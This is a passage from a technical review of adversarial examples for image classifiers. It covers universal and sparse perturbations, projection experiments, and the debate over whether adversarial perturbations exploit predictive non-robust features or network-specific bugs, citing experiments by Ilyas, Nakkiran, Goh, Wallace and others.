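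The evidence for this explanation is mostly visual. The explanation is still an important alternative to the idea that universal perturbations contain features of the new class, because the attack never uses the class scores. But a large disturbance to a layer's output is not enough to predict a high fooling rate. In VGG-16, one layer's perturbation had a singular value more than five times another's but a slightly lower fooling rate (50% versus 52%). Singular values from different layers may not be directly comparable, since layers differ in the number and scale of their outputs.

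### How much of a gradient fits in a subspace

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) studies a more flexible attack, in which the attacker chooses a subspace in advance but can use a different perturbation from it for each image. Its theorems cover two-class classifiers with a single score, whose gradient at the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary.

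Whether the attack can work depends on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. If the gradient is at right angles to the subspace, small moves within it hardly change the score. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace viable if, for most images, the gradient's projection onto it is at least a fraction α of the gradient's full length.

The gradient's projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. With k = 100 and d = 150,000, this is about 2.6%. If the decision boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation within the subspace that reaches it is about 39 times as long as the smallest perturbation overall.

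Larger random subspaces are much more useful. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that tries changes to randomly chosen input values. It succeeds on more than 98.6% of ImageNet images by perturbing as few as 1,665 input values. A random subspace with 1,665 dimensions would capture about 10.5% of the gradient's length, so the route within it would be less than ten times as long as the route along the gradient.

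An attacker who knows the gradients can do better by choosing the subspace that captures as much of their squared length as possible, much as in the singular-value test. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and the subspace captures 80% of the squared length on average. Let p be the share of images for which it captures at least half of the gradient's length. The captured squared length is at most 1 for these images and less than 0.5² = 0.25 for the rest. Therefore 0.8 ≤ p + 0.25(1 − p), so p is at least 0.55/0.75, or about 73%.

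A subspace that captures half of the gradient's length is enough for an effective attack. If the boundary is flat, staying within the subspace makes the required perturbation at most twice as long. If the gradient changes slowly enough from place to place, the theorem limits the required length to four times the margin, which is the score divided by the length of its gradient. For example, if 90% of images have a margin of at most 10, perturbations of size 40 within the subspace fool the classifier on at least 63% of images. This figure is the 90% minus the 27% whose gradients the subspace might not capture well enough.

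These guarantees use quantities that researchers can estimate from held-out images, whereas the 2017 curvature conditions are harder to check. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data and on MNIST images of 0s and 8s, and the measured fooling rates were consistent with the bounds. In these experiments, one direction accounted for far more of the gradients' squared length than any other. That is less surprising for two classes than it would be for 1,000, because the gradients of a two-class linear classifier all lie along one direction.

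Another of their theorems shows that universal perturbations can exist without shared normals. Suppose the images of one class are spread evenly through a ball in 150,000 dimensions, and the classifier gives every point outside the ball the other label. The boundary normals point equally in all directions. But nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, so adding any vector 4% as long as the radius pushes almost every image out. Real networks are less sensitive to random vectors. One about 4% as long as a typical image fooled CaffeNet only 10% of the time, so this kind of geometry alone can't explain CaffeNet's universal perturbations.

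### Sparse universal perturbations

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) describe a sparse, universal attack that changes the same few pixels in the same way in every image. They use the power method on a hidden layer, as in the dense attack, but after each step they keep only the entries with the largest effect and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number of entries kept until it reaches the target. The method can also select whole blocks instead of single pixels.

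Each perturbation was built from 256 ImageNet images and was allowed to change 5% of the pixels, or about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 image. The table compares the fooling rates of these perturbations on new images with those of the dense singular-vector attack, and includes two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT.

| Network | Sparse, single pixels | Sparse, 4 by 4 blocks | Dense, ℓ∞ size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
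| WideResNet-101 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 89.9% | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 78.5% | 34.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| ViT | 52.5% | 15.4% | 26.0% |
| DeiT | 43.4% | 22.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.1% | 13.5% |

The best sparse perturbation fooled six of the nine networks on more than half of the images. In the 2025 journal version, Kuvshinova and colleagues also report that their sparse attacks matched dense ones while changing less than 1% of the pixels.

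Kuvshinova and colleagues describe their 5% attack as significantly superior to dense ones, but the comparison is uneven. The sparse perturbation could change each selected pixel across the full colour range, while the dense one could change each value by at most 10 out of 255. If every selected pixel changed by the full range in every colour, the sparse perturbation's ℓ2 size would be 5.7 times that of the dense one.

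General damage to the image may also explain part of the success. In Modas and colleagues' control experiment, random extreme changes to well under 1% of the pixels changed 13% to 18% of labels, so changing 5% at random could do far more harm. A fair comparison would use a random pattern that changes the same number of pixels by the same amounts.

The results for transformers depended strongly on how the perturbed pixels were arranged. Using 4 by 4 blocks instead of single pixels reduced the fooling rate on ViT from 52.5% to 15.4%, but slightly increased it on the three ResNets. The most effective pattern for ViT roughly formed a grid along the boundaries between the network's input patches. The direction the attack found therefore reflects how the network divides its input into patches, and need not correspond to anything in the photographs.

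The low rates for the EfficientNets could mean that these networks are harder to fool, or only that the search worked badly on them. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest that their design restricts the flow of gradients, which would make good perturbations harder to find even if they exist.

### Shared directions without reliance

A direction can be shared by every image and still contribute nothing to accuracy, as in the linear classifier with one heavily weighted margin pixel. All of its boundary normals lie along one line, and the margin pixel accounts for 59% of their squared length. Fully darkening that pixel lowers every score by 1.2, so it is a universal perturbation for all class A images scoring below 1.2, even though the classifier does not rely on the pixel.

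The classifier with equal weights also has all its normals along one line, but it does rely on that direction. The singular values are the same for both classifiers, so they can't show whether a direction carries useful information or is mostly a weakness the classifier doesn't use.

Perturbations that transfer between networks are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network's weights. They could work because the networks share either a pattern that predicts the label or an early processing step that the same noise disrupts. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how well a network classifies ordinary images when only their components along the shared directions are kept, or when those components are removed.

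## Projection experiments: whether networks classify with the directions that fool them

A projection experiment keeps an image's components along certain directions, sets the rest to their average values, and measures how often the network still gives the right label. This comes closer than an attack to testing what the network relies on, because it uses information already present in ordinary images and measures accuracy. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) used such experiments to argue that networks classify with the same directions that make them vulnerable.

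### Directions tied to a class

Their method adapts the earlier curvature measurements so that each direction belongs to a class. For the class "frog", it works as follows:

1. Take every image that the network does not label "frog", and use DeepFool to move it to a nearby boundary with "frog".
2. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog score minus the score of the image's original class.
3. Average these matrices over all the images.
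4. Compute the eigenvectors of the average matrix, which are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalues, which give the average curvature along each direction.

A large positive eigenvalue means the frog score tends to gain on its rival when an image moves either way along the direction. A large negative one means it tends to lose ground, and one near zero means the boundary is flat along that direction. The boundaries of ReLU networks are made of flat pieces, so Jetley and colleagues estimate curvature from the change in the gradient between nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary.

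They then moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. For a Network in Network model trained on CIFAR-10, one frog direction looks like a pattern of diamond stripes. Either adding or subtracting a mild version of this pattern changed the label of a deer picture to "frog". Moving images along flat directions hardly changed any score over a wide range.

As the amount of stripe pattern varied, the frog score followed nearly the same curve for every image, only shifted up or down. The score was therefore roughly the sum of two terms, one for the amount of stripe pattern and one for everything else in the image. This explains how one pattern can push many images into the same class, and why universal perturbations produce a few dominant labels.

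Jetley and colleagues suggest that adding and subtracting a pattern have similar effects because contrast often reverses in photographs. For example, a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. The contrast between MNIST digits and their background never reverses, so networks trained on them may not show this symmetry.

### Accuracy on projected images

The projection experiments used LeNet on MNIST, Network in Network and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and a VGG network on CIFAR-100. For each class, Jetley and colleagues selected a number of the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved, both, or the flattest. They then projected every image onto the space spanned by the selected directions for all classes. For example, projecting the two-pixel image (3, 4) onto the first pixel's axis gives (3, 0). They had already subtracted the average image, so a zero stands for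 an average value.

In many cases, a fairly small number of curved directions was enough to achieve most of the network's normal accuracy, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions did much worse. Accuracy on training and test images was almost identical for the most curved directions and diverged only when flatter ones were included. At least some of the sensitive directions therefore carry patterns that generalise to new images, so quirks like the heavily weighted margin pixel can't fully explain these networks' sensitivity.

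Jetley and colleagues got similar results from a simpler version of the experiment. They computed the singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, much as in the earlier test for shared boundary normals, and projected images onto the leading or trailing vectors. With this method, they could also include AlexNet on ImageNet, though they reduced the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels a side to save memory.

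High accuracy on projected images is more informative than low accuracy. High accuracy shows that the remaining components are sufficient for classification, even in images unlike any the network was trained on. Low accuracy could mean either that the removed components carried necessary information or that the images were too unlike the training data for the network to classify.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) give an example of the second problem in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the lowest quarter of the frequency components, which describe gradual changes across the image. A DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary images classified 93.03% of ordinary test images correctly but only 27.45% of the filtered ones. The same design reached 88.51% when trained on filtered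 images, so these images still contained most of the information needed for the task. The drop varied widely between designs, and a VGG-19 trained on ordinary images still classified 61.4% of the filtered ones correctly. The poor results for flat directions may therefore understate how much useful information those directions contain.

### Attacks within the same subspaces

Jetley and colleagues next measured how much of the length of DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations, and of Simonyan and colleagues' gradient saliency maps, lay in each subspace. The share was high in the subspaces that preserved accuracy and low in the others. This is unsurprising for the saliency maps, which also use gradients.

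They also confined DeepFool to each subspace by projecting its gradients before every step. It needed large perturbations in subspaces that captured little of the original images, and small ones in subspaces where the object was still recognisable after projection. Part of this pattern is guaranteed when one subspace contains another, because the larger subspace captures at least as much of the image and its smallest successful perturbation is no larger. Comparisons between subspaces of equal dimension are therefore more informative.

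*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) reports figures for two CIFAR-10 networks. It identifies 200 directions, out of 3,072, along which the decision boundaries near many images are curved. The table shows the share of each vector's length that lies in the space these directions span.

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
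| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The difference between two images contains everything that distinguishes them, including whatever separates their classes if these differ. Only about 1% of its squared length lies in the sensitive subspace, compared with about 6% for random noise, so ordinary images vary unusually little along the directions that attacks exploit most.

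This doesn't rule out reliance on those directions, because differences between images are usually far longer than adversarial perturbations. If a difference were 100 times as long, its component in the subspace would still be about 15 times that of the attack. A network could classify by giving a large weight to a small component, which an attack could then reverse with a small perturbation.

### Useful and useless parts of one direction

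A subspace can preserve accuracy and contain the attack even if most of the attack lies in a part of it that contributes nothing to accuracy. In the linear classifier with one heavily weighted margin pixel, projecting an image onto the weight vector leaves its score, and therefore the classifier's accuracy, unchanged. The shortest attack also runs along this vector, so the projection test would suggest that the classifier uses the direction that fools it. But most of the attack's squared length falls on the margin pixel, which contributes nothing to accuracy.

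Every two-class linear classifier would pass the test in this way. One NeurIPS reviewer of *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) similarly remarked that attack directions and discriminative features coincide in linear classifiers. Testing smaller parts of a subspace separately would help, because keeping only the margin pixel would reduce the linear classifier to chance accuracy, while removing only that pixel would not lower its accuracy.

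Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar separation in a deep network. They trained a DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10, one containing only low frequencies and the other only high ones. High-frequency perturbations could change the network's labels for low-frequency images, but this vulnerability largely disappeared after further training on the low-frequency images alone. Accuracy on those images rose slightly, from 86.59% to 87.81%, so the vulnerability had not been helping the network classify them. Accuracy on the high-frequency images fell from 57.29% to 10.01%, which is no better than guessing, so directions that were only a weakness on low-frequency images had been useful for classifying high-frequency ones.

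### The downsampling test

If attacks and classification share directions, removing those directions as a defence should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images. Before passing each image to the network, they removed fine detail by shrinking it from 227 pixels a side and enlarging it again. They computed the DeepFool perturbations for the network without this step and multiplied them by factors of up to 10.

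| Reduced size (pixels a side) | Accuracy | ℓ2 size of perturbation after resizing | Fooling rate, unscaled | Fooling rate, scaled by 5 | Fooling rate, scaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 64.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 53.2 | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 46.9 | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 41.9 | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
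| 100 | 48.10% | 38.0 | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Downsampling to 100 pixels reduced the fooling rate of unscaled perturbations to 41.65%, but scaling them by 10 brought it back to 88.30%. After resizing, the scaled perturbations' length was still only about 1.5% of the image's. Size alone probably doesn't explain why they worked, since much longer random noise rarely fooled CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. DeepFool could also find shorter perturbations when Jetley and colleagues restricted it to the directions that survive downsampling. Much of downsampling's apparent protection therefore came from using perturbations designed for a different system.

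The unscaled fooling rates are harder to interpret. They rise as the images shrink, even though less of the perturbation remains. This is probably because downsampling alone changes some labels, but Jetley and colleagues do not report how often that happens without a perturbation.

The table is also evidence against the strongest form of their claim, that the directions of greatest vulnerability are the ones that contribute most to accuracy. Reducing images to 200 pixels removed about 31% of the perturbations' squared length but lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Reducing them to 100 pixels removed about 65% and lowered accuracy by less than ten points. These shares are approximate because resizing is not an exact projection, but much of each perturbation evidently consisted of fine detail that AlexNet did not need to classify most images. This suggests that the two sets of directions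 overlap partially rather than match exactly.

### Changing the patterns in the data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoid some of the problems with projected images by altering the training data and then measuring where the decision boundaries form. They define the margin in a subspace as the length of the smallest perturbation within it that changes the label, and estimate it with a version of DeepFool restricted to that subspace.

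The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, in which one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A deep network's median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 in the space of the other 99, and 102 in three random directions chosen from the noise. The network was thus much less sensitive to noise than to the useful direction, though not completely insensitive.

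For real images, the researchers measured margins in different frequency bands. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while the margins on CIFAR-10 were more even. To test whether this came from the data or the network design, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern of margins largely reversed on MNIST and ImageNet. A ResNet-50 still reached 68.12% accuracy on the swapped ImageNet images, compared with 76.15% for one trained on the original images. The swap is stronger causal evidence than a projection, because only the data changed and each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

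Removing patterns from the data had a similar effect. A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies became insensitive to high-frequency perturbations, but it still classified 89.67% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 93.03% for the standard network. The standard network's accuracy had collapsed on images without those frequencies. A network can therefore depend heavily on directions that it would hardly need if it were retrained without them. Jetley and colleagues' argument that removing sensitive directions must reduce accuracy applies best to a network whose weights stay fixed.

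Networks are not always sensitive to patterns that predict the label. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies alone identify the digits very well. Yet networks trained on ordinary digits had large margins in the high-frequency directions. The margin seems to depend on which patterns the network learns to use, not just on which patterns predict the label.

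On another artificial dataset, this choice changed suddenly as one parameter varied. The two classes could be separated either by a simple threshold along one direction or by alternating bands along another. When the parameter, which set the gap at the threshold, was below 0.2, the network used the bands and barely used the threshold direction. Above 0.5, it used only the threshold. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it did not reveal the change in the network's vulnerable direction.

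### Universal perturbations as features

Jetley and colleagues' diamond stripes had almost the same effect on every image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, go further and describe universal perturbations as features and the images as noise to them. They run an image, a perturbation and their sum through a network separately, then correlate the three lists of class scores. They treat the perturbation as dominant if the scores for the sum correlate more strongly with the perturbation's scores than with the image's.

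They first checked this measure by adding together 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified the right one 96% of the time.

A universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" dominated the image it was added to, and the scores for the sum had almost no correlation with the scores for the image alone. A universal perturbation with no chosen target dominated less strongly. With perturbations made for a single image, the scores for the sum still followed the original image more closely than the perturbation, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such perturbations form the features of the new class only in combination with the image. Evidence that universal perturbations act as features therefore doesn't automatically apply to attacks on single images.

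If images only act as noise, an attacker should be able to build a universal perturbation from unrelated pictures. Zhang and colleagues did so with scene photographs from Places365. The resulting perturbations made VGG16 assign the target label to 73.4% of ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes. Perturbations built from ImageNet training images did only slightly better. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the images used to build the perturbation still need some of the structure of real photographs.

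These features can transfer poorly between networks. A sea-lion pattern made for VGG16 led that network to label 82.90% of images "sea lion", compared with 13.69% for the closely related VGG19 and at most 0.03% for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet152. Those last three networks mislabelled 37% to 54% of the altered images, although this may include images they would have got wrong anyway. The pattern is a feature in the sense that it reliably raises one class's score, but this doesn't establish that it predicts sea lions in ordinary photographs.

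### Newer networks

Jetley and colleagues' largest experiment used AlexNet, a 2012 design, and none of their networks was a transformer. Later theory covers only part of their claim. Dohmatob and colleagues explain why the leading directions of a classifier's gradients contain successful perturbations, but they do not establish whether those directions also support accuracy.

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) compares ordinary images with PGD-altered ones in a transformer version of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. The altered images showed a strong directional bias in the model's internal features, while ordinary images produced more dispersed patterns. A score based on this difference clearly separated the two groups. This suggests that attacks on newer models also concentrate in particular directions. However, these are directions among internal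 features rather than pixels, and the experiment does not measure how well CLIP classifies ordinary images when their components along these directions are kept or removed.

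## Retraining experiments: learning from relabelled adversarial images

If a perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the label, a new network should be able to learn it from perturbed images and use it to classify ordinary ones. The network can learn nothing useful from a perturbation that only exploits a quirk of the attacked network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built training sets to test this and concluded that standard attacks work at least partly by altering patterns that help networks classify ordinary images.

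### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and write E for the average over labelled images.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0. On average, its sign then tends to agree with the label.
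- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ. It still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can make the average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and returns the sign of the total. Normal training uses any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

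*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature equals its usefulness minus ε/s, where ε is the ℓ2 distance the attacker can move an image and s is the standard deviation of the data along the feature's direction. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two features each have a usefulness of 0.3. If s is 5 for the first feature, its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If s is 0.1 for the second, its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 5 = −4.7. Linear features are therefore fragile in directions along which ordinary images vary little.

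Goh demonstrates a weakness in the definition by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture predicts the label because of its robust part, but an attacker can reverse it through its fragile part, so it counts as useful and non-robust. The heavily weighted margin pixel similarly contaminates the linear classifier's score. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, arguing that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. The evidence for non-robust features therefore has to come from the experiments.

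### Images matched to a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, against perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5. They then built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features this network uses:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and record the activations in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores.
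2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change this second image by gradient descent until its activations are close to those of the dog.
4. Add the result to the new training set with the label "dog".

The starting image is random, so what remains of it should, on average, be unrelated to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure using a normally trained network instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with and without attacks.

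| Training | No attack | ℓ2 size 0.25 | ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Normal, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Normal, images matched to the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Normal training without attacks on images matched to the robust network produced considerable robustness. The control rules out the matching procedure itself as the cause. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps made little difference, so a weak attack is also unlikely to explain the robustness.

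*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that no single part of normal training, such as the optimiser or the network design, can be the whole cause of vulnerability, because the same parts produced a much more robust network once the data changed.

It is less clear what the matching removed. The researchers could not directly control features outside the robust network, and assumed that matching the activations would leave them unchanged. They also compared the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The new network did not simply copy the robust network's weights, because the result held for networks of other designs. But it may have inherited robustness even if the matching did not remove exactly the non-robust features from the data.

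### Relabelled adversarial images

The other construction tests whether fragile patterns are enough for classification on their own:

1. Train a network normally.
2. Give each training image a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every bird gets the target "cat" and every deer gets "dog".
3. Use PGD to push the network's prediction towards the target, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
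4. Replace the true label with the target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by about 2.3 steps on the 255-step scale. To a person, the training set would look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

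| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so both networks learned something that works on ordinary images. They also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If each class contributes equally, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But training on the fixed-target set would not encourage this answer, since none of its dog pictures is labelled "dog".

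Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two other researchers, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result with their own versions of the experiment.

This experiment can expose a weakness to a useless feature that the singular-value and projection tests would miss. Suppose an attack darkens only the margin pixel in the linear example and labels the image "class B". A new classifier could learn that a dark margin pixel means class B, but this rule would not help it classify ordinary images, where the pixel is always white.

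### Why fixed targets are the harder test

When targets are chosen at random, a network might learn from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by at most 0.1. The label is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

If the targets are random, half of the cats keep the label "cat", and the attack raises their feature to 1.1. The other half get the label "dog", and the attack lowers their feature to 0.9. The average product of feature and label, for both cats and dogs, rises from zero before the attack to (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1. The perturbations therefore create a weak but correct link between a robust feature and the label.

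With fixed targets, every cat gets the label "dog". The attack lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, so its product with the label is −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will classify ordinary cats as dogs. A network that does well on ordinary images has to learn from something else in the perturbations, even though the visible object also predicts the training label perfectly.

Goh (2019) measured how much robust features contribute in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, proved that they resist perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 0.25, and trained a linear classifier on these features alone. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, with fixed targets.

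Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so the leak may account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. That share could be larger still if nonlinear robust features also leak. With fixed targets, he found no sign of a leak and considers it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy.

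Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the fixed-target network had learned from the visible objects in its training images. If it had learned only from these objects, it would label ordinary birds "cat" and ordinary deer "dog". Its predictions matched these shifted labels on 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of images and the true labels on 5.8%. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these perturbations gave the new network little to learn from besides the objects.

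The preference for fragile patterns was weaker in Nakkiran's replication with PGD. With ℓ2 perturbations, the new network matched the true labels on 33.2% of images and the shifted labels on 27.3%. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the original paper had asked how sensitive the result was to perturbation size. Nakkiran's ℓ2 limit was 2.5, five times the original, but he also used fewer attack steps and a different network, so the reason for the weaker effect is unclear. In every version, accuracy on the true labels was well above chance.

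The fixed-target result also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. If an attack reversed only the useless part of a mixture, the robust part would still match the original object and predict the wrong label, so a network trained on such images would do badly on ordinary ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition allows mixed features, but point out that mixtures could not have produced the 43.7% accuracy.

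### Learning and transfer

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that alters those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured the trained network's accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained each design normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it.

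The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by the adversarial examples. The same pattern appeared in an experiment suggested by Nakkiran, which counted an attack as successful only if it produced the target label.

The link is only a correlation across five designs, which is a small sample. Designs that process images much as a ResNet-50 does might both learn more easily from its perturbations and be easier to fool with them, whatever the perturbations contain. Shared features are still the more natural explanation, because the relabelling result shows that the perturbations contain something that helps classify ordinary images.

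### Perturbations with nothing to learn

Nakkiran set out to make perturbations that fool one network without containing features of the target class. He trained eleven CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and attacked one of them. Each step of his attack changes the image to make that network more confident in the target class and the other ten, on average, more confident in the true class.

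The table compares these perturbations with standard PGD ones. Transfer is the share of targeted attacks that also produced the target label on a freshly trained network. The last two columns show the results of repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| Attack | Success on attacked network | Transfer | New network: true labels | New network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
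| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost entirely from the visible objects. His perturbations are therefore adversarial bugs, meaning that what fools the attacked network does not help a new one classify ordinary images. He concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

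The attack explicitly raises the other networks' confidence in the true class, so it may add non-robust features of that class, which would make the shifted labels easier to learn. If so, a low score on the true labels wouldn't prove that the perturbation contains no predictive pattern. But it would still be hard to explain the fooling by shared features of the target class, since the perturbations almost never made a new network choose that class.

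Nakkiran also built a dataset in which he could rule out fragile patterns that predict the correct label. It contains black images and white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped almost all of its test predictions. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training data, so its vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

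Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network would not be enough to make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations fit the trend from the five network designs, since the perturbations hardly transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

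Two attacks can thus fool the same network on the same image within the same size limit, one by using a transferable feature and the other by exploiting a quirk of that network.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

This kind of learning may not require perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data and used it to relabel the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels and leaving the images unaltered. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

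Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. He considers training on relabelled adversarial images a special case of distillation. In a more extreme example, he used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

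In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say they had feature distillation in mind. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn the same association from that mistake, and that association will help it recognize real frogs. On this view, the new network does well only because the old one's features were already useful.

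Another of Wallace's examples is harder to explain in this way. He gave 32 random points in a plane random labels, so there was no pattern to find, and fitted a small network to them. A new network trained only on adversarial versions of the points, all with wrong labels, still got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Apparently, enough adversarial examples can reveal the shape of a simple decision boundary even when the boundary follows no useful feature.

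Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues doubt that this could happen with a large network, because a few thousand examples are far too few to constrain it. They also cite Nakkiran's perturbations, which matched the attacked network's predictions just as well but did not allow a new network to recover the attacked network's decisions. This is a good argument against the idea that any labels from a trained network would be enough.

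Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of fragile features, because his networks could learn from visible cues such as a green background. The evidence for fragile features comes from the small size of the perturbations and the use of fixed targets.

### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also study a simple model in which they can calculate the effect of adversarial training. The data form two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. A classifier fitted by maximum likelihood gives each coordinate a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that varies little gets a large weight, even if the two classes are close together along it.

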